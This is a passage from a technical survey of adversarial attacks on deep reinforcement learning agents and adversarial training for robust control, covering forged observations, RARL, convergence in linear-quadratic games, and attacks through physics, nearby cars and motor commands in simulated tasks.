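An attacker trained by reinforcement learning must learn by trial and error which false observations cause trouble later. The two-step attack in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Weng et al., 2020) instead gives the attacker a model of the dynamics.

In the first, the attacker records states, actions and next states, and trains a network F to predict the next state, so that s(t+1) ≈ F(s(t), a(t)). In the second, it uses F to plan a sequence of perturbations δ that will bring the victim close to a bad state s*:

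minimise over δ: Σₖ ‖s(k) − s*‖², where s(k+1) = F(s(k), π(s(k) + δ(k))) and |δ(k)| ≤ ε

Because F and π are both neural networks, the attacker can compute how a perturbation now will affect the state several steps later, and adjust the whole sequence of perturbations together. In the battery, feedback makes the effect of a false reading fade within a few hours. An attacker has more reason to plan ahead against a walking robot, where a small error can grow until the robot falls.

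Weng and colleagues tested the method on four MuJoCo tasks: Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid. It lowered the agent's reward and drove the agent into unsafe states much more effectively and efficiently than model-free attacks, which don't use a model of the dynamics.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) describes a small experiment with an attack that used a learned model to plan three steps ahead, aiming to push the victim as far as possible from its predicted path. Against agents trained to resist attacks, it was about as strong as the maximal action difference attack, which doesn't plan ahead. The researchers considered the result preliminary and thought a better-tuned model might help. The attack also had a weaker aim, since a robot can leave its predicted path without ending up anywhere dangerous.

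*Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) extended the approach to teams of agents that each control some of the joints of one simulated body. The attacker fitted its model to one million recorded transitions, and either chose a failure state from knowledge of the task or learned one from the data. Across four versions of the Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d tasks, the attack was stronger than the model-free attacks it was compared with. A learned model can also reduce how often the attacker must interact with the real system. *SEBA* (2025) uses one to generate imagined experience for training an image attack, and uses a substitute value function so that the attacker does not need access to the victim's internals.

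The agents attacked in these experiments contain no explicit equations of motion, but their bodies still follow the simulator's physics, and an attacker can learn a usable approximation of that physics from recordings. Li and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to learn one, because a model-based controller already contains the equations. The dynamics attacks of the same period change the physics, but neither of these kinds of attacker has to.

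### False observations that mean something

Most of these attacks change each pixel or sensor value by no more than ε. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this limit had made recent defences look better than they were. Pixel noise rarely changes what an image shows. In images from a driving simulator, pedestrians appear in the same places even when ε is 15/255, and a defence that filters out noise can recover the original scene.

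The paper's attack, SHIFT, generates a new image with no limit on how far its pixels can differ from the original. It uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a realistic image remains. The attacker trains the model on recordings of normal play to produce a plausible next frame from the preceding ones. During an attack, the attacker steers each stage towards frames that make the victim choose an action of low value in the true state. A second network corrects the image if it starts to look unrealistic. Like Lin and colleagues' attacker, SHIFT can attack only in states where the choice of action matters most.

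SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on the true history and might remove a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate scene. SHIFT-I bases each frame on the false frames the victim has already seen, so it can show a continuous false sequence of events in which the car has already passed the crossing.

One of the strongest defences the researchers tested was DP-DQN, which combines a diffusion model that cleans up observations with a cautious policy. In the game Freeway, it scored about 29 points under pixel attacks with a budget of 15/255. That is about what it scores with no attack, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers. SHIFT-O reduced its score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6. In the driving simulator, where an undefended agent scores 40.3 without an attack, SHIFT-I reduced the scores of all six agents tested, five of them defended, to 6.2 or less.

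These tests assume a powerful attacker that knows the victim's policy and defences and sees the true state at every moment. The reported attack rates also mean different things for SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I. At a rate of 25%, SHIFT-O shows the true frame the rest of the time, and five of the six victims in the game Doom still scored at least 55 points, compared with a normal 75. At the same rate, SHIFT-I keeps replacing frames between attacks so that its false observations stay consistent, and only the steering towards bad actions is limited to 25%. SHIFT-I does much more damage in Doom, but it also interferes far more.

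### When the dynamics expose a false observation

An agent that knows the dynamics can work out which true states are still possible. It starts with a set M of candidate states. After each observation, it keeps only the candidates that the attacker could have altered into that observation within the budget. After each action, it uses the dynamics to update every remaining candidate. If no candidate is left, the observation contradicts the model.

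Suppose the battery's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5, the agent knows that x is between 0 and 1, and it takes the action u = 0.5 with no demand. The new x must be between −0.5 and 0.5. A reading of 0.8 is possible and narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.5. A reading of 1.2 would require x to be at least 0.7, so something must be wrong. But if demand can differ from the forecast by up to 0.4, x could be as high as 0.9, and the agent would accept the reading of 1.2. Uncertainty about the dynamics therefore makes forged readings harder to detect.

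An attacker who stays within the budget cannot trigger this alarm, however accurate the model is, because the true state is always among the candidates. The agent can still use the candidates to limit the damage, by choosing the action whose worst outcome across them is best. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* examines which part of this defence provides the protection. Earlier work applied the worst-case rule both when learning the values of actions and when acting on them. PB-GT collects its training data cautiously and under attack, but learns action values and acts on them in the ordinary way.

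PB-GT was about as vulnerable as standard Q-learning, so training on attacked observations gave little protection by itself. Most of the protection came from applying the worst-case rule while acting. On a 5 × 5 grid with a prize and a bomb, the researchers trained 21 attackers and recorded each agent's worst score across all of them and the no-attack case. Switching the cautiously trained agent from the ordinary rule to the worst-case rule improved this score in 89.6% of 500 runs. The table compares standard Q-learning with the full worst-case method. For the small grid, the attacked scores are these worst scores. For the other two tasks, they are scores against one type of attacker matched to each agent.

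| Task | Q-learning | Q-learning, attacked | Worst-case method | Worst-case, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 7.4 | −969 | −687 | −744 |
| Continuous grid | 4.1 | −20.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| CartPole | 500 | 300 | 500 | 420 |

On the small grid, the defence makes the agent perform very badly when nobody attacks. A false reading can be off by one cell, so the agent usually has to consider several possible cells, some of them next to the bomb. It became so cautious that about 70% of its episodes without an attack ran to the 1,000-step limit. It was also less certain of its position without an attack, with 3.6 possible cells on average against 2.5 under attack. The researchers suspect that an error of one cell is too large for such a small map, but they haven't tested a larger one. The rule also takes longer to compute, from 2.3 times as long per decision on the continuous grid to 34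 times on CartPole. On CartPole, the protection weakened once the budget rose above 0.05.

Unlike these attacks, SHIFT does not stay within the budget, so in principle it can be detected by checking observations against the dynamics. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames, as in SHIFT-O, breaks the continuity of the scene, though spotting this in a complex environment requires detailed knowledge of what can happen there. SHIFT-I is harder to catch because each false frame is a plausible continuation of the last. The paper measures this continuity by how far pixels shift between frames, which is weaker evidence than a check against the physics. SHIFT-I also generates each frame without using the victim's most recent action, so an agent that compared each frame with the command it had just given might notice a mismatch. A single trustworthy observation of the true state would also expose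 the deception, if it arrived before the crash.

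## 2017 to 2020: adversaries trained to push the agent, and why the training can fail

While some researchers forged observations, others trained adversaries to push the agent's body as it learned, so that the agent could cope with conditions its simulator gets wrong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), by Lerrel Pinto and three colleagues, gave this method its name and applied Morimoto and Doya's idea of a learned disturber to deep neural networks and simulated robots.

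### Modelling errors as forces

An agent that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over on a real robot with a different mass or friction. A designer could vary these quantities during training, but Pinto and colleagues thought it infeasible to list everything that might differ, so they represented all such differences as extra forces. If the real floor is rougher than the simulated one, for example, the added friction acts like a force on the feet opposing their motion.

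For an error in mass, the equivalence is exact. Suppose the simulator uses a mass m, but the real mass is m + Δm. A force F then produces an acceleration a with F = (m + Δm)a, which rearranges to

ma = F − Δm·a

The simulator would therefore produce the right motion, despite its wrong mass, if something also pushed the body with a force of −Δm·a.

There are too many possible forces to try them all, so RARL trains a second agent to find the harmful ones. At each step, both players observe the state s. The agent chooses an action a, the adversary chooses a force f, and the agent receives a reward r while the adversary receives −r. With π as the agent's policy and ν as the adversary's, the game is

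max over π, min over ν: E[ Σₜ r(s(t), a(t), f(t)) ]

Pinto and colleagues relate this game to conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst few per cent of conditions. The adversary steers training towards those conditions, and its maximum force determines how extreme they are. If that force is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Both players start with random policies, and training alternates between them:

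1. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent plays against it and updates its own policy with TRPO.
2. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns, also with TRPO, to reduce the agent's reward.
3. The two steps repeat, for 100 rounds on the easiest task and 500 on the others.

The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise adapt to the habits of one particular opponent.

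Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in the MuJoCo simulator and chose where the adversary could push in each.

| Task | What the agent controls | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | A cart that balances a pole | The centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | Six joints of a two-legged runner | The torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Two joints of a three-part swimmer | The centre of the body |
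| Hopper | Three joints of a one-legged robot | The foot |
| Walker2d | Six joints of a two-legged walker | Both feet |

The adversary can therefore do things that the agent cannot. Pinto and colleagues write that if both had the same controls, the two would be like a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car.

The adversaries learned sensible tactics. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay underneath and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down. Against Hopper, the adversary pushed backwards while the robot was in the air and pulled up on the foot while it was on the ground, which reduced its grip.

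### What the training achieved

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with each method, using different random seeds. The table gives the score and standard deviation of each method's best agent with no adversary present.

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
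| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

RARL's best agent scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The paper's claim that RARL is better even without an adversary is based on the average over all 50 agents, which was higher on the last four tasks. Ordinary training on a task like Walker2d often fails to produce a stable walk, so a method can raise the average by failing less often without improving the best run.

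To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues trained agents with the standard mass and friction and then tested them with different values. RARL agents kept more of their reward when the mass of the torso or pole changed and when friction changed. They also did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The paper presents these results only as graphs. In Hopper and Walker2d, the adversaries could push only on the feet while the mass test changed the torso, so the agents coped with a change that their adversary could not have imitated directly.

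In another test, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. Other researchers later used this set-up to attack finished agents. RARL agents again did better, which is less surprising because they had trained against similar adversaries. All these tests were in simulation, so they don't measure how well the agents would transfer to a real robot.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) instead let the adversary disturb the agent's actions, either by occasionally replacing the chosen action with its own or by adding a perturbation to it. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) applied adversarial training to autonomous driving and added a penalty for large disturbances, because an unrestrained adversary could make the training collapse.

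A recent aircraft simulation shows how much the result can depend on the length of training. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained agents to steer a small uncrewed aeroplane along a looping path in wind. Their adversary altered the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, within limits on the size and speed of the change. For comparison, they trained other agents with random errors under the same limits. They tested every agent against an adversary that had trained on a separate, model-based controller, so its attacks were not tailored to any of the agents.

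| Type of error in training | Rounds of training | Mean distance from path | Largest distance, averaged over flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 rounds, the agents trained with an adversary were the worst of the four groups, probably because the adversary was changing its tactics while they were still learning to fly. After 500 rounds they were the best. Each row averages only four agents, but the result is fairly consistent. The four successful agents trained with an adversary had mean errors between 4.05 and 4.45 metres, compared with 4.37 to 5.34 metres for the eight trained with random errors. Marquis and colleagues caution that a different formulation of the problem could give different results.

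### The same game in a linear system

More training solved the problem in the aircraft study, but the alternating loop does not guarantee that it will. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined the loop in the linear quadratic game from H-infinity control, whose exact solution is known. They write the system as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Cw(t). Ru is the weight on the agent's control u, and Rw is the adversary's penalty for each unit of squared disturbance w, called λ in the battery game. Both players use linear rules, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to find the gains K and L.

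In their main example, A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, Ru = 1 and Rw = 2.0736. If nobody acts, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. With both players acting, each step multiplies it by

A − BK − CL = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

The system is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium of the game, where K = −5.50 and L = 0.88, the multiplier is 0.36.

Training can fail even when it starts from a K that stabilises the system by itself. K = −4.6 does so, since 2.7 − 2.07 = 0.63, which is below 1. But when Zhang, Hu and Başar held this K fixed and let the adversary improve L from zero, L kept rising until the system became unstable. Even a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ did not prevent this, because the adversary has no best L against this K.

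A steady push shows why. With K = −4.6, a constant disturbance of one unit holds the state about 0.41 away from its target. The agent's cost is then 3.64 per step, and the adversary's penalty for the disturbance is 2.07. The adversary therefore comes out ahead by 1.57 per step for as long as it keeps pushing, and a push ten times as large makes that margin a hundred times as large. The table compares K = −4.6 with two other values of K. Its third column gives the agent's cost per step under the most damaging sustained push, per unit of squared disturbance.

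| Agent's gain K | Multiplier without adversary | Cost of worst sustained push | Adversary's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 3.64 | None |
| −5.50 | 0.23 | 1.17 | L = 0.88 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.88 | L = −2.56 |

The adversary has a finite best reply in the last two rows because the push costs the agent less than the price of 2.07. Zhang, Hu and Başar call the general requirement the robust stability condition. K must stabilise the system when there is no adversary. In addition, the backward calculation for the adversary's best reply must have a finite solution P, where Px² is the highest total cost that the adversary can cause from state x, and Rw − CᵀPC must be positive. This last inequality means that the price of a larger push rises faster than the damage it does. In one dimension the whole condition reduces to

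|C| √(Q + Ru K²) / (1 − |A − BK|) < √Rw

In the example, K stabilises the system by itself between about −8.22 and −3.78, but the robust stability condition holds only between about −6.66 and −4.95. The ordinary LQR gain, −5.20, is within the narrower range, so it would be a safe starting point here. The LQR gain is not always safe, however. In the battery system, a steady push of one unit adds 3.6 an hour to the LQR controller's cost, so with a penalty of λ = 3 the adversary could increase its payoff without limit.

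### How a good start can still fail

Training can still fail from a start that meets the condition if each player trains for too long against a fixed opponent. In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and Başar started from K = −6.6, which meets the condition, and gave each player 100 updates per turn. The adversary settled on L = −2.56, which made the multiplier −0.65, so the system was still stable. But when they held L fixed and let the agent improve K, the agent's updates moved the system straight towards instability.

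The agent was exploiting the penalty on the adversary's pushes. With L fixed at −2.56, the adversary pushes in proportion to x whatever the agent does, and its penalty of 2.0736 × 2.56² ≈ 13.6 for each unit of x² is subtracted from the agent's cost. The agent's cost per step is therefore (1 + K² − 13.6)x², or (K² − 12.6)x². This is negative once K is closer to zero than about −3.55, so the agent can lower its total cost by keeping the state far from its target. From a starting state of x = 1, the total cost is 54 at K = −6.6, 4.6 at K = −4, and −54 at K = −3. It then falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. A controller with that gain would be useless even without the adversary, because the state would grow by 38% at every step.

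In a real contest, the adversary would change its rule long before this point. The remedy of Zhang, Hu and Başar gives it the chance to do so. Their double-loop algorithm trains the adversary to its best reply, changes K by one small step, trains the adversary again, and so on. The agent never has time to exploit an outdated opponent. The update is

K′ = K − η × (natural gradient of the cost at K and L(K))

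where L(K) is the adversary's best reply, η is the step size, and the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient rescaled by how much the state varies. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if the first K meets the robust stability condition and η is below a stated limit, every later K meets it too. The gains also converge to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks at least in proportion to 1/N after N steps. In the example, the largest permitted first step moves K from −6.6 to about −5.78, already close to the equilibrium at −5.50.

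The algorithm needs a safe starting gain, so Zhang, Hu and Başar also give a method for finding one. The left side of the one-dimensional condition measures how strongly the controlled system amplifies disturbances. Their method starts from any stabilising K, tests small changes in each direction to see which way reduces the amplification, and moves K that way until the condition holds. Starting from K = −4.6, which had failed before, the method found a gain that met the condition. From there, even a simple loop with one update per player reached the equilibrium. In their simulations, such simple loops usually worked from a robustly stable start, but some versions that gave the adversary several updates per turn failed. The proof doesn't cover any of these simple loops.

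In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2020), one referee pointed out that fully linear systems are rare in practice, and asked why someone who knows the system's equations would not use classical robust control instead. Another objected that the guaranteed rate of convergence is slow, and that the faster variant requires a model of the system. The analysis also assumes that the controller can measure the whole state.

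The failures may not carry over directly to Pinto and colleagues' robots either. Their adversary has a maximum force but no penalty for using it, so the agent cannot improve its score by making the adversary use more force, as it does at K = −6.6. But a policy can still look better and better against a fixed opponent while becoming worse at the real task. Since the loop can fail even in one dimension with exact gradients, the method doesn't ensure success in a complex simulator, and each trained policy has to be tested.

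### When the adversary makes the task impossible

Pinto and colleagues had already warned that a strong enough adversary can always stop the agent from completing its task. Suppose the battery's charger can move at most one unit an hour and the adversary can move two. The adversary can then increase the deviation by at least one unit every hour, whatever the agent does. Every policy fails, so the agent has little to learn from. But if the adversary is weak, the agent never meets difficult conditions.

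One response is to restrict the adversary directly, as Ma and colleagues do by penalizing large disturbances and Marquis and colleagues do by limiting how fast the aerodynamic coefficients can change. Another is to let the adversary choose the physics only once per episode, so it cannot change them at every step to suit the agent's position. But *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that this kind of restriction may miss weaknesses that appear only when an attack comes at a particular moment.

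*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) instead penalizes the adversary heavily for choosing infeasible conditions. Conditions are feasible if some policy could earn a return of at least λ, a chosen threshold, under them. In the paper's example, a robot must decide whether to fetch a bowl that the adversary has hidden in an easy, awkward or locked cabinet. Without the penalty, the adversary uses the locked cabinet often enough that the robot learns not to try. With the penalty, the adversary's best choice is the awkward cabinet, and the robot always tries.

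Lanier and colleagues compared this method with ordinary worst-case training, random variation and a method that looks for conditions where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Agents trained with their method had the highest worst-case reward over feasible conditions in a grid world and three MuJoCo tasks. They chose these environments because they could calculate which conditions were feasible and so check the results. The designer no longer has to set a limit for every physical quantity, but still has to choose λ. Training also has to estimate the best achievable score under each set of conditions, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

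A fixed threshold doesn't account for how much the agent has learned so far. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with an adversary that pushes at random and gradually make it more purposeful. The adversary chooses each push f in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(−J(s, f)/α)

where J is the return the agent can expect after that push, and α is a temperature. Suppose one push would leave the agent with a return of 5 and another with 10. At a temperature of 50, the adversary chooses the more harmful push 52% of the time. At 5 it does so 73% of the time, and at 1 more than 99%. The algorithm, called QARL, lowers the temperature automatically, but only as far as it can without letting the agent's expected return fall below a set level.

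Reddi and colleagues tested QARL and four other adversarial methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks. The table gives each method's average change compared with SAC, a standard training algorithm, without an adversary. "Under attack" apparently means the return against a new adversary trained on the finished agent. "Changed physics" means the return with different masses, friction and similar properties, and no adversary.

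| Method | How it differs from RARL | Under attack | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | – | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | Adds noise to the learning updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | Raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | Raises the maximum force automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Makes the adversary less random over time | +4.2% | +48.7% |

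On this reading, every method except QARL made agents worse at resisting an adversary than if they had never trained with one. Reddi and colleagues deliberately chose strong disturbances, which they blame for hindering the agents' learning. QARL and Force Curriculum both make training harder at a pace that suits the agent. QARL may have done better because a random adversary can still push hard, so the agent meets large forces from the beginning, though not at the worst moments. In a separate task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze in a side wind. The QARL agent learned to anchor itself with one leg and could withstand winds four times as strong as those in training. The RARL agent never learned to reach the goal.

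### Easing off in dangerous states

A robot that can easily absorb a push in mid-stride may be unable to recover from the same push when it is already falling. Two papers from 2026 therefore adjust the adversary to the agent's current situation.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that a RARL adversary kept a simulated walker in states with a low, tilted torso and almost no speed, where it had little chance to learn to walk. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

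−(r + R(s))

where r is the agent's reward and R(s) measures danger, for example how far the torso has dropped below a safe height. The adversary still gains when the agent does badly, but loses when the agent is close to falling. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum. On the Walker-Run task, an adversary that eased off in dangerous states led to much higher returns than one that ignored the danger. An adversary that attacked harder in those states did the most damage to training. RACER also penalises disagreement between the two networks that estimate the value of each action, since attacks make these estimates drift apart.

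Wu and colleagues report that RACER had the highest average score against newly trained adversaries on all four of their tasks, but its lead was often small or uncertain. On Walker-Run, RACER scored 300, RARL 258 and QARL 254, with standard deviations of about 50 over five runs. On Hopper-Stand, RACER's average of 190 had a standard deviation of 191. On Cartpole-Balance, the three methods were within one point of each other. RARL did slightly better than QARL on two of the four tasks, so QARL's large advantage in Reddi and colleagues' study may depend on the tasks and the strength of the disturbances.

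RACER needs a designer to specify which states are dangerous. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the returns the agent can still achieve. Its example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In an open field, the agent can recover from almost any disturbance, but on the bridge a strong attack makes success impossible. Training should teach the agent to avoid the bridge if there is another route. If there isn't, the adversary has to weaken its attacks there, or the agent will learn nothing.

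The method does this by limiting the adversary separately for each state s and action a. Let Q be the best return possible without an attack and Q_worst the best return possible under the strongest attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if some policy could still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst)

If these returns are 100 and 20, and α = 0.6, the adversary must leave the agent able to earn a return of at least 68. The value of α also determines how cautious the agent becomes. The agent switches to a safer route roughly when the return it gains in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the return it loses in normal conditions. This multiple is 1.5 at α = 0.6 and about 0.43 at α = 0.3.

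In a grid world where the adversary altered the dynamics, ordinary worst-case planning was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. The reward-preserving version with α = 0.3 reached the goal while still accounting for attacks. That experiment used known transition probabilities. In deep reinforcement learning, a network has to estimate the return for each attack strength, and the adversary uses these estimates to choose strengths that should preserve enough reward.

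The only tests of the deep version used observation attacks on one task, HalfCheetah, with three random seeds. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength did well only near that strength. Training with α = 0.6 gave better results than fixed or random strengths over most of the range, and preserved more of the normal score. The researchers left dynamics attacks for later work, so the only direct evidence that the method helps against them comes from the grid world.

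### The price of robustness

Even a well-trained robust controller may do worse than an ordinary one when nobody attacks. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, calculated this loss for linear systems. Their system experiences random noise w and an adversary's disturbance δ at the same time:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) + δ(t)

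The adversary has a limit on its average squared disturbance, which the calculation converts into a penalty of λ per unit of squared disturbance. Unlike the adversaries in deep reinforcement learning, this one needs no training, because the equations give its best disturbance exactly. In one dimension, this disturbance is P/(λ − P) times the state that the system would otherwise reach next. For the battery at λ = 4, the adversary adds 78% to the amount by which the battery would otherwise be off target at the next step.

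The battery example also shows how the performance lost to robustness varies. The table gives the hourly cost under random noise with a variance of one and under a steady push of one unit.

| Price λ | Controller's rule | Cost under random noise | Increase over LQR | Cost under steady push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary (LQR) | u = 0.618x | 1.618 | – | 3.62 |
| 16 | u = 0.647x | 1.621 | 0.16% | 3.39 |
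| 8 | u = 0.680x | 1.629 | 0.70% | 3.16 |
| 4 | u = 0.758x | 1.673 | 3.4% | 2.74 |
| 2 | u = x | 2.000 | 24% | 2.00 |

At λ = 8, the controller's cost in normal conditions rises by only 0.7%, while the cost of a steady push falls by 13%. Further robustness raises the normal cost much more, by about 20% between λ = 4 and λ = 2. Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the extra cost that are both proportional to 1/λ², so doubling λ should cut it to about a quarter. The battery roughly follows this rule, with extra costs of 0.0547, 0.0113 and 0.0026 at λ = 4, 8 and 16.

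The bounds also depend on the system. Robustness adds little to the control cost when the controller can easily move the state in every direction, but adds much more when some disturbances remain large even under the ordinary controller. If the charger moved the battery by only half a unit for each unit of u, the extra cost at λ = 8 would rise from 0.7% to about 13%.

These results are compatible with those of Pinto and colleagues, whose best agents on HalfCheetah and Walker2d did better in normal conditions after training with an adversary. LQR is already the best possible controller for normal conditions, so any change to it must worsen its performance there, but TRPO isn't guaranteed to find the best controller for a simulated robot. If ordinary training stops at a mediocre way of walking, an adversary can push the agent out of it, and the agent may improve more than it loses by becoming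 robust.

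## From 2019: attacks on trained agents through physics, actuators and other agents

Robust adversarial training attacks an agent while it is still learning. From 2019, researchers used similar attacks to make trained agents fail. A trained agent is easier to attack because its policy no longer changes while the attacker learns. The attacker may change the physics, move objects around the agent, alter the commands to its motors, or take part in the task as another agent.

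### Searching for harmful physics

A robot that has learned to hop with one distribution of mass may fall over with another. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for physical constants that would make a trained agent fail in a particular way, such as a hopping robot turning over or a car leaving the road. If M stands for the constants, π for the victim's policy and s* for the bad state the attacker wants at time t, the attacker solves

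minimise over M: ‖ s* − E[ s(t) | π, M, s(0) ] ‖

In the MuJoCo simulator, M contained the masses and inertias of the robot's parts, 32 numbers for HalfCheetah and 20 for Hopper. In the driving simulator TORCS, it contained 10 numbers for the road's friction and bumps. The attacker could change the constants by up to 10% of their original size.

Xiao and colleagues compared two search methods. A random search tries arbitrary constants and checks where the victim ends up. An adversarial search trains a second agent to propose changes and rewards it with 1 divided by the remaining distance to the target state s*. Both methods require running the victim many times under altered physics, but not access to its weights. The table gives the final distance from s*, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

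| Task | Adversarial search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.0017 | 1.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.76 | 7.91 |
| TORCS | 22.75 | 25.02 |

The trained attacker brought Hopper almost exactly to the target, but in TORCS it came only 9% closer than random search. The results don't give the distance for a victim with unaltered physics, so it is unclear how far either search moved the victim towards the target. The targets came from runs of the same agents under abnormal physics, so at least one set of constants leads to each target, though not necessarily one within the 10% limit.

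A 10% change would do little to the battery. Suppose any deviation grows by 10% an hour and the charger delivers only 90% of what the controller requests. If the battery starts one unit off target, the total cost under the rule u = 0.618x rises from 1.62 to 1.96. If it starts on target and no demand arrives, the altered physics has no effect, because it only multiplies existing deviations. Hopper is more vulnerable because it is always moving and a small error can tip it over.

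Xiao and colleagues consider changed physics a more realistic threat than forged observations or actions, because the attacker doesn't have to break into any software. Someone could alter a road surface or add weight to a robot. But the attacker still has to find the right alteration, probably in a simulator, and it will work on the real system only if the simulator is accurate enough.

### Moving the surrounding cars

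Instead of changing the physics for a whole episode, an attacker can change the situation at each step. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the victim's own estimates to choose the change. PPO trains a critic alongside the actor that chooses actions, and the gradient of the critic's value estimate V gives the direction in which a small change lowers that estimate fastest:

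η = −ε ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

Here x is the current observation and ε is the size of the change. The attack then alters the simulator so that the true state matches x + η. In a motorway simulation, the attack changed the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and in the game Flappy Bird it moved the obstacles up or down. The victim observes the new situation correctly, but that situation is harder to handle.

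Schott and colleagues also tried changes based on the actor's gradient, which make the victim less sure of its preferred action, and tried applying both kinds of change to the observation alone. On the motorway, real changes did more damage than false observations. The critic's gradient worked better for real changes, and the actor's for false observations. The critic plays no part in choosing actions, so an observation that it rates as dangerous may not lead the actor to do anything harmful. Conversely, the actor may be unsure in a state where every action is safe.

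They also compared these attacks with adversaries trained in the style of RARL. The gradient attacks did more damage when ε was small, probably because a trained adversary then has trouble distinguishing the effect of its own actions from ordinary variation. The trained adversaries did more damage when ε was large, since they could learn sequences of changes that led to greater damage later.

The attacker needs the critic's weights and a way to move the other cars. A PPO agent can drive without its critic, so an attacker who copied only the deployed policy might have to train a new critic by watching the agent. This is less of a problem for the paper's main purpose, training robust agents, because a designer has both networks. Agents trained against the critic-based attack in light traffic later drove in dense traffic about as well as agents trained in it.

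For the battery, the critic's estimate would be −1.618x², so the attack always pushes the battery further from its target. A push of 0.1 adds 0.34 to the total cost if the battery is one unit off target, but only 0.016 if it is on target. An attacker who pushes the battery therefore gains by choosing when to push, unlike one who forges its readings.

### Altering the commands to the motors

An attacker with access to the link between a controller and its motors can add a perturbation to each action. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) studies how such an attacker should distribute a limited perturbation budget. The paper's myopic attack can change each action by at most b. Its look-ahead attack has a total budget B for the next H steps and can divide it unevenly among them.

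The look-ahead attacker has the victim's network and a copy of its environment, and repeats the following steps:

1. It runs the copy forward for H steps and calculates the most harmful change to each action.
2. It divides the remaining budget among those steps, giving more to the steps with larger calculated changes.
3. It divides each step's share among the motors.
4. It applies only the first change, subtracts it from the budget and plans again.

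The attack uses the receding-horizon method of model predictive control. The attacker uses a proxy instead of calculating the victim's true future reward. For a PPO victim, it assumes that actions with high probability under the victim's policy are good, and pushes the action towards less likely ones.

Lee and colleagues tested both attacks on a PPO agent landing a simulated spacecraft, with b = B/H so that both attackers had the same total budget. With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack reduced the agent's reward. At B = 5 both did, but the look-ahead attack reduced it much more. Its advantage shrank at larger budgets, where both attacks were very harmful. The look-ahead attack also showed which motors mattered most, usually using more of its budget on the vertical engine than on the sideways ones. In one episode it made the spacecraft take off again after landing and hover until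 time ran out, wasting fuel.

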